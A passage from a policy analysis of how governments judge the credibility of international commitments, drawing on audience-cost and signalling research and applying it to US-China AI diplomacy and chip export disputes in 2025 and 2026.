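| They object selectively | 30% | 60% | 43% | 72% |
| They object routinely | 60% | 65% | 58% | 63% |
| They never dare to object | 0% | 0% | Does not arise | 60% |

These numbers illustrate Schultz's argument. When a government's critics are selective and don't object to a promise, its credibility rises from 60% to 72%. A government that silences its critics gains nothing from their silence, because everyone knows they would have been silent anyway. The neighbour still starts at 60%, or higher if the government has a good record of keeping promises, but domestic agreement can't raise that starting figure.

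The neighbour should also avoid counting the same objection more than once. Its belief falls to 27% if two officials object independently, but should stay at 43% if the second only repeats the first. For example, the 2015 letter to Iran signed by 47 senators was much closer to one signal than to 47 independent ones.

How much an objection matters depends on who makes it. Suppose the official in the interview runs the office that would have to send the warnings. Officials like her rarely attack a promise in public if they intend to carry it out, so the 30% in the calculation should be much lower, perhaps 5%. The neighbour's belief would then fall to about 11%. If the critic is a backbencher with no power over the office, the diplomats can largely ignore him.

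### Do voters punish broken words?

Michael Tomz tested audience costs in 2007 with a survey experiment in which more than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. In another, he said from the start that the United States would stay out. The invader won in both. About 49% of people disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with about 33% for the one who stayed out. Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, the 16-point gap is good evidence that people cared about the broken threat itself.

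Tomz's experiment is weaker evidence about real crises, because respondents read a short story in which the president's failure was obvious and no politician or television presenter defended him. Tomz also varied how far the president had gone before backing down. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that he found greater political damage if fighting had begun, but not if the president had only made a show of force. This fits badly with models in which each step leaders take toward war makes backing down more politically damaging.

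In a survey experiment on Americans, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a president who backed down from a threat lost much less support if he said that new information had changed his mind. This makes audience costs a less reliable way to enforce promises about AI, because the technology changes every few months and a minister will nearly always have new information to cite.

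Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) separated two reasons people disapprove of a president who makes a threat and then backs down. Some disliked the inconsistency, while others disliked that the president had made a threat at all. A promise to share test results should cause much less disapproval of the second kind.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) were more sceptical of the theory. They studied real crises and found that domestic audience costs rarely mattered. Leaders usually avoided clear threats because they wanted to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier words, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to use it. They also found that authoritarian governments on the receiving end of threats didn't reason about audience costs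 as the theory expects, so those costs couldn't make the threats much more credible.

Snyder and Borghard's findings and Tomz's can both be right. Voters may dislike a broken promise when it is plainly described to them, but real leaders seldom give them such a clear case. Audience costs are also hard to study historically because, if they work, leaders will avoid situations in which they would incur them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) deals with this by estimating the costs from a model of how states behave. It concludes that higher costs help countries stand firm once a dispute has begun, but also encourage them to start disputes. Credibility therefore doesn't necessarily make relations between countries safer.

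### What foreign governments believed

Voters' reactions are only half of the theory. The other half is whether foreign governments notice.

Roseanne McManus measured how firmly American presidents publicly expressed resolve during military disputes after the Second World War. In a 2014 article, she found that firmer statements were associated with better outcomes for the United States. In a 2017 book, she argued that this depended on whether the president could follow through, militarily and politically. Other governments have less reason to believe a president if people who could block his policy disagree with it.

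Her evidence is observational, so it can't rule out that presidents speak more firmly when they already expect to win. It is still some of the most useful evidence for judging a promise about AI, because it draws attention to whether opponents of the promise have any power to stop it.

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) studied which Soviet signals made the White House more worried that the Soviet Union would use force. They analysed more than 18,000 American government documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off the Western powers' access to West Berlin.

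In the April 2018 version of their study, Katagiri and Min drew private statements from 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats, and public statements from 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases. They used 3,726 internal documents to measure the White House's reactions. They also collected newspaper reports of 91 hostile acts, such as the building of the Berlin Wall and the detention of military convoys. They read a small sample of the documents, marked the passages that expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to find similar passages in the rest. They then compared the signals with the White House documents week by week, for about 300 weeks.

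The table shows how much one extra signal increased the number of White House documents expressing concern, which averaged about 2.5 a week. It counts only statements from high-ranking Soviet sources. Each range comes from two versions of the analysis, one of which controlled for elections and other disputes.

| Soviet signal | Immediate increase | Long-term increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 4.5% to 5.8% | 11.6% to 14.9% |
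| Private statement | 2.1% to 3.3% | 5.4% to 8.4% |
| Public statement | 0.7% to 1.1% | 1.8% to 2.8% |

The estimates for public statements are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The simplest version of audience cost theory predicts the opposite, that public statements are more credible because breaking them is embarrassing.

Katagiri and Min think the explanation is noise. Soviet officials made many public statements and varied them to suit different audiences, while their private messages were more consistent. Public statements were noisier than private ones even between June and November 1961, the most dangerous months of the crisis, when a government with a serious message had strong reason to be clear.

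A single leader can do the same damage by contradicting himself. Katagiri and Min note that Kennedy undermined his own firm line on Berlin by suggesting that the United States was open to a permanent division of the city, which made his later statements less credible to Moscow. They also describe how President Richard Nixon put American forces on high alert during the Middle East war of October 1973. The alert was a public and costly move meant to impress the Soviet Union, but many Soviet leaders concluded that he was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

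The study assumes that if Soviet threats and White House worries rose in the same week, the threats helped cause the worries. It also covers only one crisis, and a White House that already had excellent diplomats in Moscow and Bonn. A small country without such diplomats might have to rely much more on public statements.

### Do approved agreements last longer?

If a legislature's support makes a promise more credible, agreements it has approved should last longer. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested this on 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012. About 5% were treaties in the American sense, which need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, which are equally binding in international law but don't need that vote.

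Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements last using survival analysis, a method common in medical research. After accounting for the subject, the partner country and the president who signed, he found that treaties lasted much longer. In his model, a typical treaty had about a 14% chance of ending within the period, compared with about 40% for a similar executive agreement. He suggested that presidents show how seriously they take a promise by going to the trouble of winning a Senate vote.

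If that were the reason, treaties should have a bigger advantage when the Senate is hostile, since the vote then takes more effort. The advantage was slightly bigger, with treaties ending at about 27% of the rate of executive agreements when the president had little support in the Senate and about 31% when he had more. Nyarko called this result preliminary, because no president in the period could get a treaty approved without votes from the other party.

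Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that many agreements end because the parties planned for them to end. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four agreements on farm exports in the 1950s and 1960s and changed the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure, although the two governments were cooperating throughout. In a sample of 76 American agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date and to cover subjects where conditions were hard to predict.

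Her objection is strong because Nyarko didn't control for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Senate approval may still explain some of the gap, but it's unclear how much.

Koremenos also argues that an end date can make a promise more credible. Coffee-exporting countries accepted quotas in 1962 partly because they knew they could renegotiate them. Similarly, Ruritania might honour a two-year agreement on AI tests but abandon a permanent one once the tests became outdated. A foreign government should therefore not assume that a short agreement shows weak commitment.

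Neither scholar's data settles much about current AI diplomacy, which relies mostly on political commitments. Nyarko's dataset excludes these commitments, which Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

### From threats to promises

Most of this research is about threats, and a promise to share information differs from a threat in ways that matter.

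Audience costs are likely to be weaker for promises to share information about AI incidents than for the threats to use force in Tomz's experiment, because voters can't punish a failure they haven't heard of. Voters can usually see whether a leader has sent troops, but a failure to report an AI incident is much harder to spot unless a leak or a journalist reveals it.

Voters may not care much even if they find out about a broken commitment. Stephen Chaudoin (2014) ran a survey experiment that asked Americans about trade barriers that would break an international agreement. Trade is closer to AI cooperation than war is. People with firm opinions on trade paid little attention to the agreement, while those without them were more likely to object to breaking it. If Ruritania's voters already distrust the neighbour, the government may even gain support by withholding a test result from it.

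Opposition parties also know less about these promises. Schultz's argument works best if the opposition can judge whether the government means what it says. A party may have a good idea of whether voters would support a war, but it can't easily tell whether the safety institute has permission to send a classified result abroad. Its endorsement then shows that it likes the policy and would probably continue it after an election, which is still valuable because a new government can drop a political commitment.

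McManus's point about the ability to follow through applies here almost unchanged. Putnam's version is "involuntary defection", in which a leader wants to keep a promise but is blocked at home, as Bush was in *Medellín*.

Katagiri and Min's findings probably also apply, though less certainly, because their study measured how a rival reacted to hostility. Their result suggests that a government confused by contradictory public statements about AI should ask someone senior for a private explanation. But private messages also let a government tell two neighbours different things, which neither will notice until they compare what they were told.

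In information sharing, the closest equivalent to a "hostile act" is a helpful one, such as a warning that embarrasses the sender. Suppose Ruritania tells its neighbour that a model made by Ruritania's biggest company has got into the neighbour's tax records. A government that only wanted to appear cooperative would be unlikely to send that warning. The warning should therefore raise the neighbour's confidence more than a dozen communiqués would, and an objection from a member of parliament the following week should reduce that confidence very little.

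### Signals about AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied the theory of signalling to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They recommend "costly signals", which are promises that a government or company would pay a political, reputational or financial price for breaking. They describe four kinds, and Ruritania could use all of them:

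- It could tie its hands by promising in public to report every serious incident, so that failing to do so would be embarrassing.
- It could sink costs by building a warning centre that has no other use.
- It could pay in instalments, for example by letting foreign inspectors visit its data centres every year.
- It could accept a reducible cost, meaning one that is high at first but falls later, such as designing models that are easier for outsiders to understand.

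The first of these relies on audience costs, so the doubts about them apply here too. The other three look more promising for AI because they depend less on whether voters are paying attention. But as CSET acknowledges, signals can force a choice between transparency and privacy or security. For example, inspectors who confirm that Ruritania is keeping its promise might also learn how its best model works.

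Imbrie and colleagues use the term "multivalent signaling" for sending more than one signal at once. The signals can support or contradict each other, and in AI they often come from companies as well as governments. A president's promise to be careful is more believable if the country's leading AI company says the same. If the company is telling investors that it will release its next model as soon as possible, foreign officials have to guess whether the president or the company will prevail. CSET warns that companies' incentives may differ from those of their home governments.

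Companies can also send costly signals. The CSET report gave the example of Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. Anthropic gave up an early lead by waiting, so the delay was better evidence of caution than a statement would have been. The report compared Anthropic with its competitor OpenAI, where Toner was then on the board, and the comparison annoyed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Such a signal can quickly go out of date, since a company that waited in 2022 may not wait under different competition.

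*Decoding Intentions* recommends that governments practise with costly signals in exercises with allies and rivals. This is sensible because officials could discover in rehearsal that their counterparts read a message differently. For instance, Washington and Beijing could each write down what they would conclude if the other's leader promised restraint while one of its ministries announced a faster military AI programme.

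Signals about AI are harder to interpret than many older military signals. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that the same general-purpose model can serve civilian and military users, and that adapting it from one to the other is getting cheaper. Foreign governments can't tell from a large data centre what its owner wants it for, so they have to rely more on what officials say about their intentions. This makes contradictions between those statements more damaging.

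*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how developers can show good intentions, and two of its questions are useful to governments. The first is how easily someone can fake a signal. Ruritania can easily say it cares about safety without meaning it, but it would struggle to fake a year of accurate test results that its neighbour has checked. The second is how a signal's meaning changes over time. If other governments start rewarding every country that opens a safety institute, countries with no interest in safety will open one too, and a new institute will be weaker evidence of good intentions than before.

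None of these works on AI measures how officials respond to contradictory signals, as Katagiri and Min did for Berlin. The advice in the AI works is reasonable but mostly borrowed from studies of older weapons and crises. Some governments may also be inconsistent on purpose. The American Academy in Berlin advertised a lecture in June 2026 on what happens to credibility when policy is deliberately inconsistent and ambiguous, including towards allies.

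If a government contradicts itself equally often whether or not it means a promise, listeners learn almost nothing from each contradiction and will stop reacting. But they will also learn less from its reassurances. A government that is deliberately unpredictable about tariffs may then struggle, in an emergency, to convince another country that its AI agent got into that country's power grid by accident.

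## Judging contradictory signals in AI diplomacy since 2025

An embassy that hears a president announce an AI dialogue and then dismiss the idea a day later has to report something to its capital that evening. It can sort out most contradictions with five questions:

1. Did the speaker have authority over the subject?
2. Does the statement contradict the content of the commitment, or only its tone?
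3. Did the government's conduct change?
4. Did the other government act differently?
5. Did anyone correct the record?

Suppose Ruritania has promised to warn its neighbour of serious AI incidents within 24 hours. If Ruritania's president calls the neighbours thieves at a rally, he has authority but has contradicted only the tone of the promise. If he says "They'll hear about our accidents when they own up to theirs", he has contradicted its content, and the neighbour should ask which statement is policy. If Ruritania's duty officer stops answering the telephone, the promise has already failed and the neighbour can ignore the speeches.

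An official can answer the first two questions in an hour by reading the texts. The third and fourth may take weeks and must be answered from what people did. An economist's opinion about what Beijing thinks doesn't answer the fourth question, though it may suggest where to look. Even a clear "no" to the fourth doesn't prove a contradiction was harmless, because a government that has lost faith in a warning channel may keep attending the meetings while quietly planning to do without it.

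### Trump on working with Xi

On 26 September 2026, less than a day after the White House announced the dialogue with China and the incident channel, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

*Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, paraphrases Trump as saying on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. Trump's directly quoted words are milder. He said that the United States was leading and "I want to keep it that way", and that it already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways". Some later accounts, such as Cybernews' *Trump announces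 “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, repeat the refusal but omit the remark about already working with Xi's government.

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's account of his talks with Xi, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

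Nobody in the American government has more authority than Trump, so this case depends on the second question. Governing AI means making rules about what companies may build and sell, and governments can exchange warnings without agreeing on those rules. Ruritania could ban driverless lorries while its neighbour allowed them, and each could still telephone the other when a lorry crossed the border out of control. So neither the remark of 29 September nor the one in Shenzhen contradicts a promise to exchange warnings.

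The remark "I would rather not integrate" comes closer to a contradiction. A useful warning includes at least some details, such as what the model did and how its operators stopped it. If American officials treated the remark as an instruction, they might send warnings with too little detail for Beijing to use. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's hope of exchanging testing methods with China.

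Beijing learned little from Trump's later remarks, because it had heard the same position before it agreed to the dialogue. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reports that Trump wrote before his talks with Xi on 24 September that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". A week earlier, his adviser David Sacks had argued against slowing development because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" what China does (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)).

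Trump's boasting about the American lead in AI may even have helped diplomacy with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. This is plausible, but Chan is inferring what Trump thinks, and nothing that happened in the autumn confirms it.

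American conduct did not visibly change. Neither government announced that it was leaving the dialogue or the channel. On 2 and 3 November, American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington for the first session of a working group on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The group deals with a separate military undertaking from September, so its meeting is only indirect evidence about the AI channel, but it does show that the president's remarks had not stopped officials from discussing how to prevent a crisis.

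China's conduct did not visibly change either. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety, much as he had in Washington. Trump didn't take back any of his remarks, but Bessent restated the commitment in a speech on 10 November.

Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Greer, the U.S. trade representative, had confirmed "no specific new AI developments" from the September summit. The White House fact sheet listed both the dialogue and the channel as developments. Greer may have meant that the leaders added nothing to what he and Bessent had already discussed with the Chinese in Manhattan. If he meant that there was no channel, he contradicted the content of the commitment. In that case, the fact sheet should prevail because it is a formal text from the president's office and the Chinese account matches it.

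### The Treasury and Commerce secretaries on chips

On 13 November, Bessent complained on CNBC about delays at the Commerce Department, which controls exports of advanced technology. He said that Commerce "has the pen", but that his own department, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, on an export control list.

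Most later accounts of the quarrel go back to an Associated Press story, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026), which called Bessent's comments an unusually public rebuke. Newspapers and websites carried the story in several versions, whose headlines vary more than their facts. The short *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (Associated Press) makes the dispute sound personal. The longer *Bessent says Commerce Department responsible for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber) has a calmer headline but describes a "split" in the cabinet. All three use the same quotations, and Bessent does not name Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in any of them.

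The Associated Press attributes the claim that Lutnick personally resisted tighter limits to the New York Times. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to the AP's questions. Megaspeed says that it takes American export law seriously and that there is "no evidence" it shipped chips to China illegally.

An embassy should have paid more attention to Bessent's claim that Trump had made it very clear that "China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". Almost a year earlier, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that a week after the interview, Bessent himself was discussing how few H200s the Chinese had ordered. He may have named the wrong chip, or described what Trump wanted to happen outside the licensing scheme. Either way,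 a foreign official who took his statement as American policy would have been mistaken.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. These details come from *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which HeadTopics editors compiled with AI from reports by The Straits Times and CNA.

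Bessent's rebuke of Lutnick probably didn't produce the export rule that followed within three days, though it may have affected the timing. A department is unlikely to write such a rule over a weekend, and the Treasury and State departments helped to draft the latest curbs, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

Trump did not publicly settle the dispute. When reporters asked him on 16 November about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, he replied that you don't want "to insult China just before you get there". According to American press reports, he had postponed even tougher limits.

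The quarrel did not put any promise to China at risk. The Americans had kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI incidents, and neither government's account of the summit mentions data centres in Singapore. The new rule is a real change of conduct, and China could reasonably call it unfriendly, but it doesn't stop either government from sending a warning.

#### What China did, and what analysts think it thought

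China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The foreign ministry also objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi went to the airport the next day to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Chinese readout of the meeting did not mention chips. Xi said only that the two countries should manage differences they could not yet resolve.

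Analysts have drawn bolder conclusions. According to the Bloomberg report, Chinese officials realise that divisions inside the administration are driving the latest curbs, which gives Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with Trump. The report gives no source for this claim, which appears between two quotations from Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis. It could be her view or something Chinese officials told the reporters. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expressed a similar view under his own name, saying that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) is the original report.

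The airport welcome proves little by itself. It fits the theory that Xi was courting the president against the American cabinet. But Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, thought he was simply returning a courtesy, since Trump had met Xi's plane in September. China would have had good reason to protest against the rule and welcome the president even if the cabinet had been united.

China objected to the chip rule but kept the summit and the AI talks going. There is no good evidence that the cabinet quarrel itself changed how much Chinese officials trusted the AI channel.

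The quarrel could still harm the AI dialogue. Bessent leads the talks, but the government's main civilian testers work at CAISSI, inside Lutnick's department. If the two countries are to compare testing methods, Bessent needs Lutnick to lend him people who know them, and a public complaint on television may make that harder.

### From Bletchley and Seoul to Paris

The United States backed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories agreed to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and to develop their own policies to address them, working together where appropriate. In May 2024 the Biden administration joined nine other countries and the EU in the Seoul Declaration, which treated safety, innovation and inclusion as linked goals.

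Three weeks into Trump's second term, the United States refused to sign the final statement of the Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance told the summit on 11 February 2025 that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Reuters had reported before the summit that the US delegation would include nobody from the American safety institute.

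Vance had the authority to represent the new administration, and no other American official contradicted him. Refusing to sign the Paris text didn't break an earlier promise, since neither earlier declaration obliged a government to sign the next one. The Paris text was also about rather different subjects, such as access to AI in poorer countries and AI's energy use, so a government could reject it and keep studying whether models help people build weapons.

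The speech was a clearer break than the refusal, and the administration's conduct matched it. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked a 2023 order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But the safety institute continued under a new name and kept testing models with the British. The administration abandoned much of the policy behind the two declarations but kept much of the technical work.

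It is harder to tell whether other governments changed course because of the Americans. Britain also refused to sign, and three days after Vance's speech it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. It cited national security for both decisions, and the order of events can't show whether American policy influenced either one.

The American government had changed its policy rather than made a mistake, so nobody corrected the record. A diplomat in Paris could easily have understood what the government thought. If she made a mistake, it was assuming in 2024 that an American position would survive an election because every American official was repeating it.

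### The results side by side

| Question | Trump's remarks on China and AI, autumn 2026 | Treasury and Commerce on chips, November 2026 | Refusal of the Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the speaker have authority? | Yes | Bessent for the AI talks, but not for chip controls | Yes |
| Content or only tone? | Tone, although "not integrate" comes close to content | No promise to China on this subject | No specific promise broken, but the policy behind two declarations dropped |
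| Did conduct change? | Not visibly | Yes, through the rule of 16 November | Yes, mostly at home |
| Did the other government act differently? | No sign that China did | China protested against the rule but kept the summit and AI talks | Britain also refused, for its own stated reasons |
| Did anyone correct the record? | Bessent restated the commitment, without mentioning the remarks | No | No mistake to correct |
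| Result | Promise to exchange warnings intact | Real dispute, no broken commitment | Change of policy |

I'm least sure of the first column. The incident channel has had little time to fail, and a president who dislikes opening up to China may hesitate when the first embarrassing warning reaches him. The test only checks whether he has contradicted the promise so far, so he could pass and still break it later.

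### Repairing a contradiction

Private reassurance is the quickest way to correct a misleading signal. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not planning one. When the call became public a year later, some Republicans accused Milley of disloyalty. He told the Senate that the defence secretary had directed him to convey the message and that it reflected President Trump's intentions.

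Milley's defence depended on his having had permission. An official who reassures a foreign government without permission adds another unauthorised statement to the ones that caused the trouble. A private message also reaches few people. Ruritania's president might calm the neighbour with a call, but Ruritania's own duty officers would still have heard only the rally speech.

A written correction can reach both audiences. It should name the commitment, state that it still applies and come from somebody with at least as much authority as the person who caused the confusion. For example, it might read, "Ruritania will continue to warn its neighbour within 24 hours, as agreed on 3 May. The president's remarks on Saturday concerned trade." Correcting a head of government is difficult because his staff can't overrule him and he may well repeat the remark, as Biden did over Taiwan.

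Officials can avoid that problem with a confirming act, an action that the commitment requires or that would make little sense without it. They might send a test message through the channel or give the other government the name of the officer on duty, neither of which requires anyone to admit that the president misspoke.

Bessent's speech of 10 November is the best documented attempt to confirm the AI commitments after Trump's remarks. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he spoke at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York and that the Treasury released his prepared text. He said that the government had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", as Sputnik quotes him, and that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for warnings. Crediting Trump made the dialogue a presidential project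 again, rather than a Treasury one, without requiring him to withdraw anything.

Bessent did not present the speech as an attempt to clear up the contradictory signals, and he may simply have been preparing for Shenzhen. It came six weeks after Trump's remark about governing AI with Xi, a delay that would be far too long in an emergency. A short test call between the two duty offices would have been more convincing than a speech. If American officials privately reassured Beijing in the meantime, neither government has disclosed it.

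### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi will next have a chance to confirm the September commitments, or make them less clear, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The United States, as host, has cut back the agenda. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that people familiar with the plans saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

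By early December it wasn't certain that Trump and Xi would meet. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come in two weeks and that "we will meet in Miami", according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on 4 December he told reporters only that China and Russia would be represented in some way, according to the Greek site myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*.

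The first of the five questions resolves this, because Trump can confirm whom he has invited but only the Chinese government can confirm who is coming. None of these remarks changes the results in the table. A jointly published threshold for warnings would strengthen the first result, and the second would need revising if China suspended the channel over chips.
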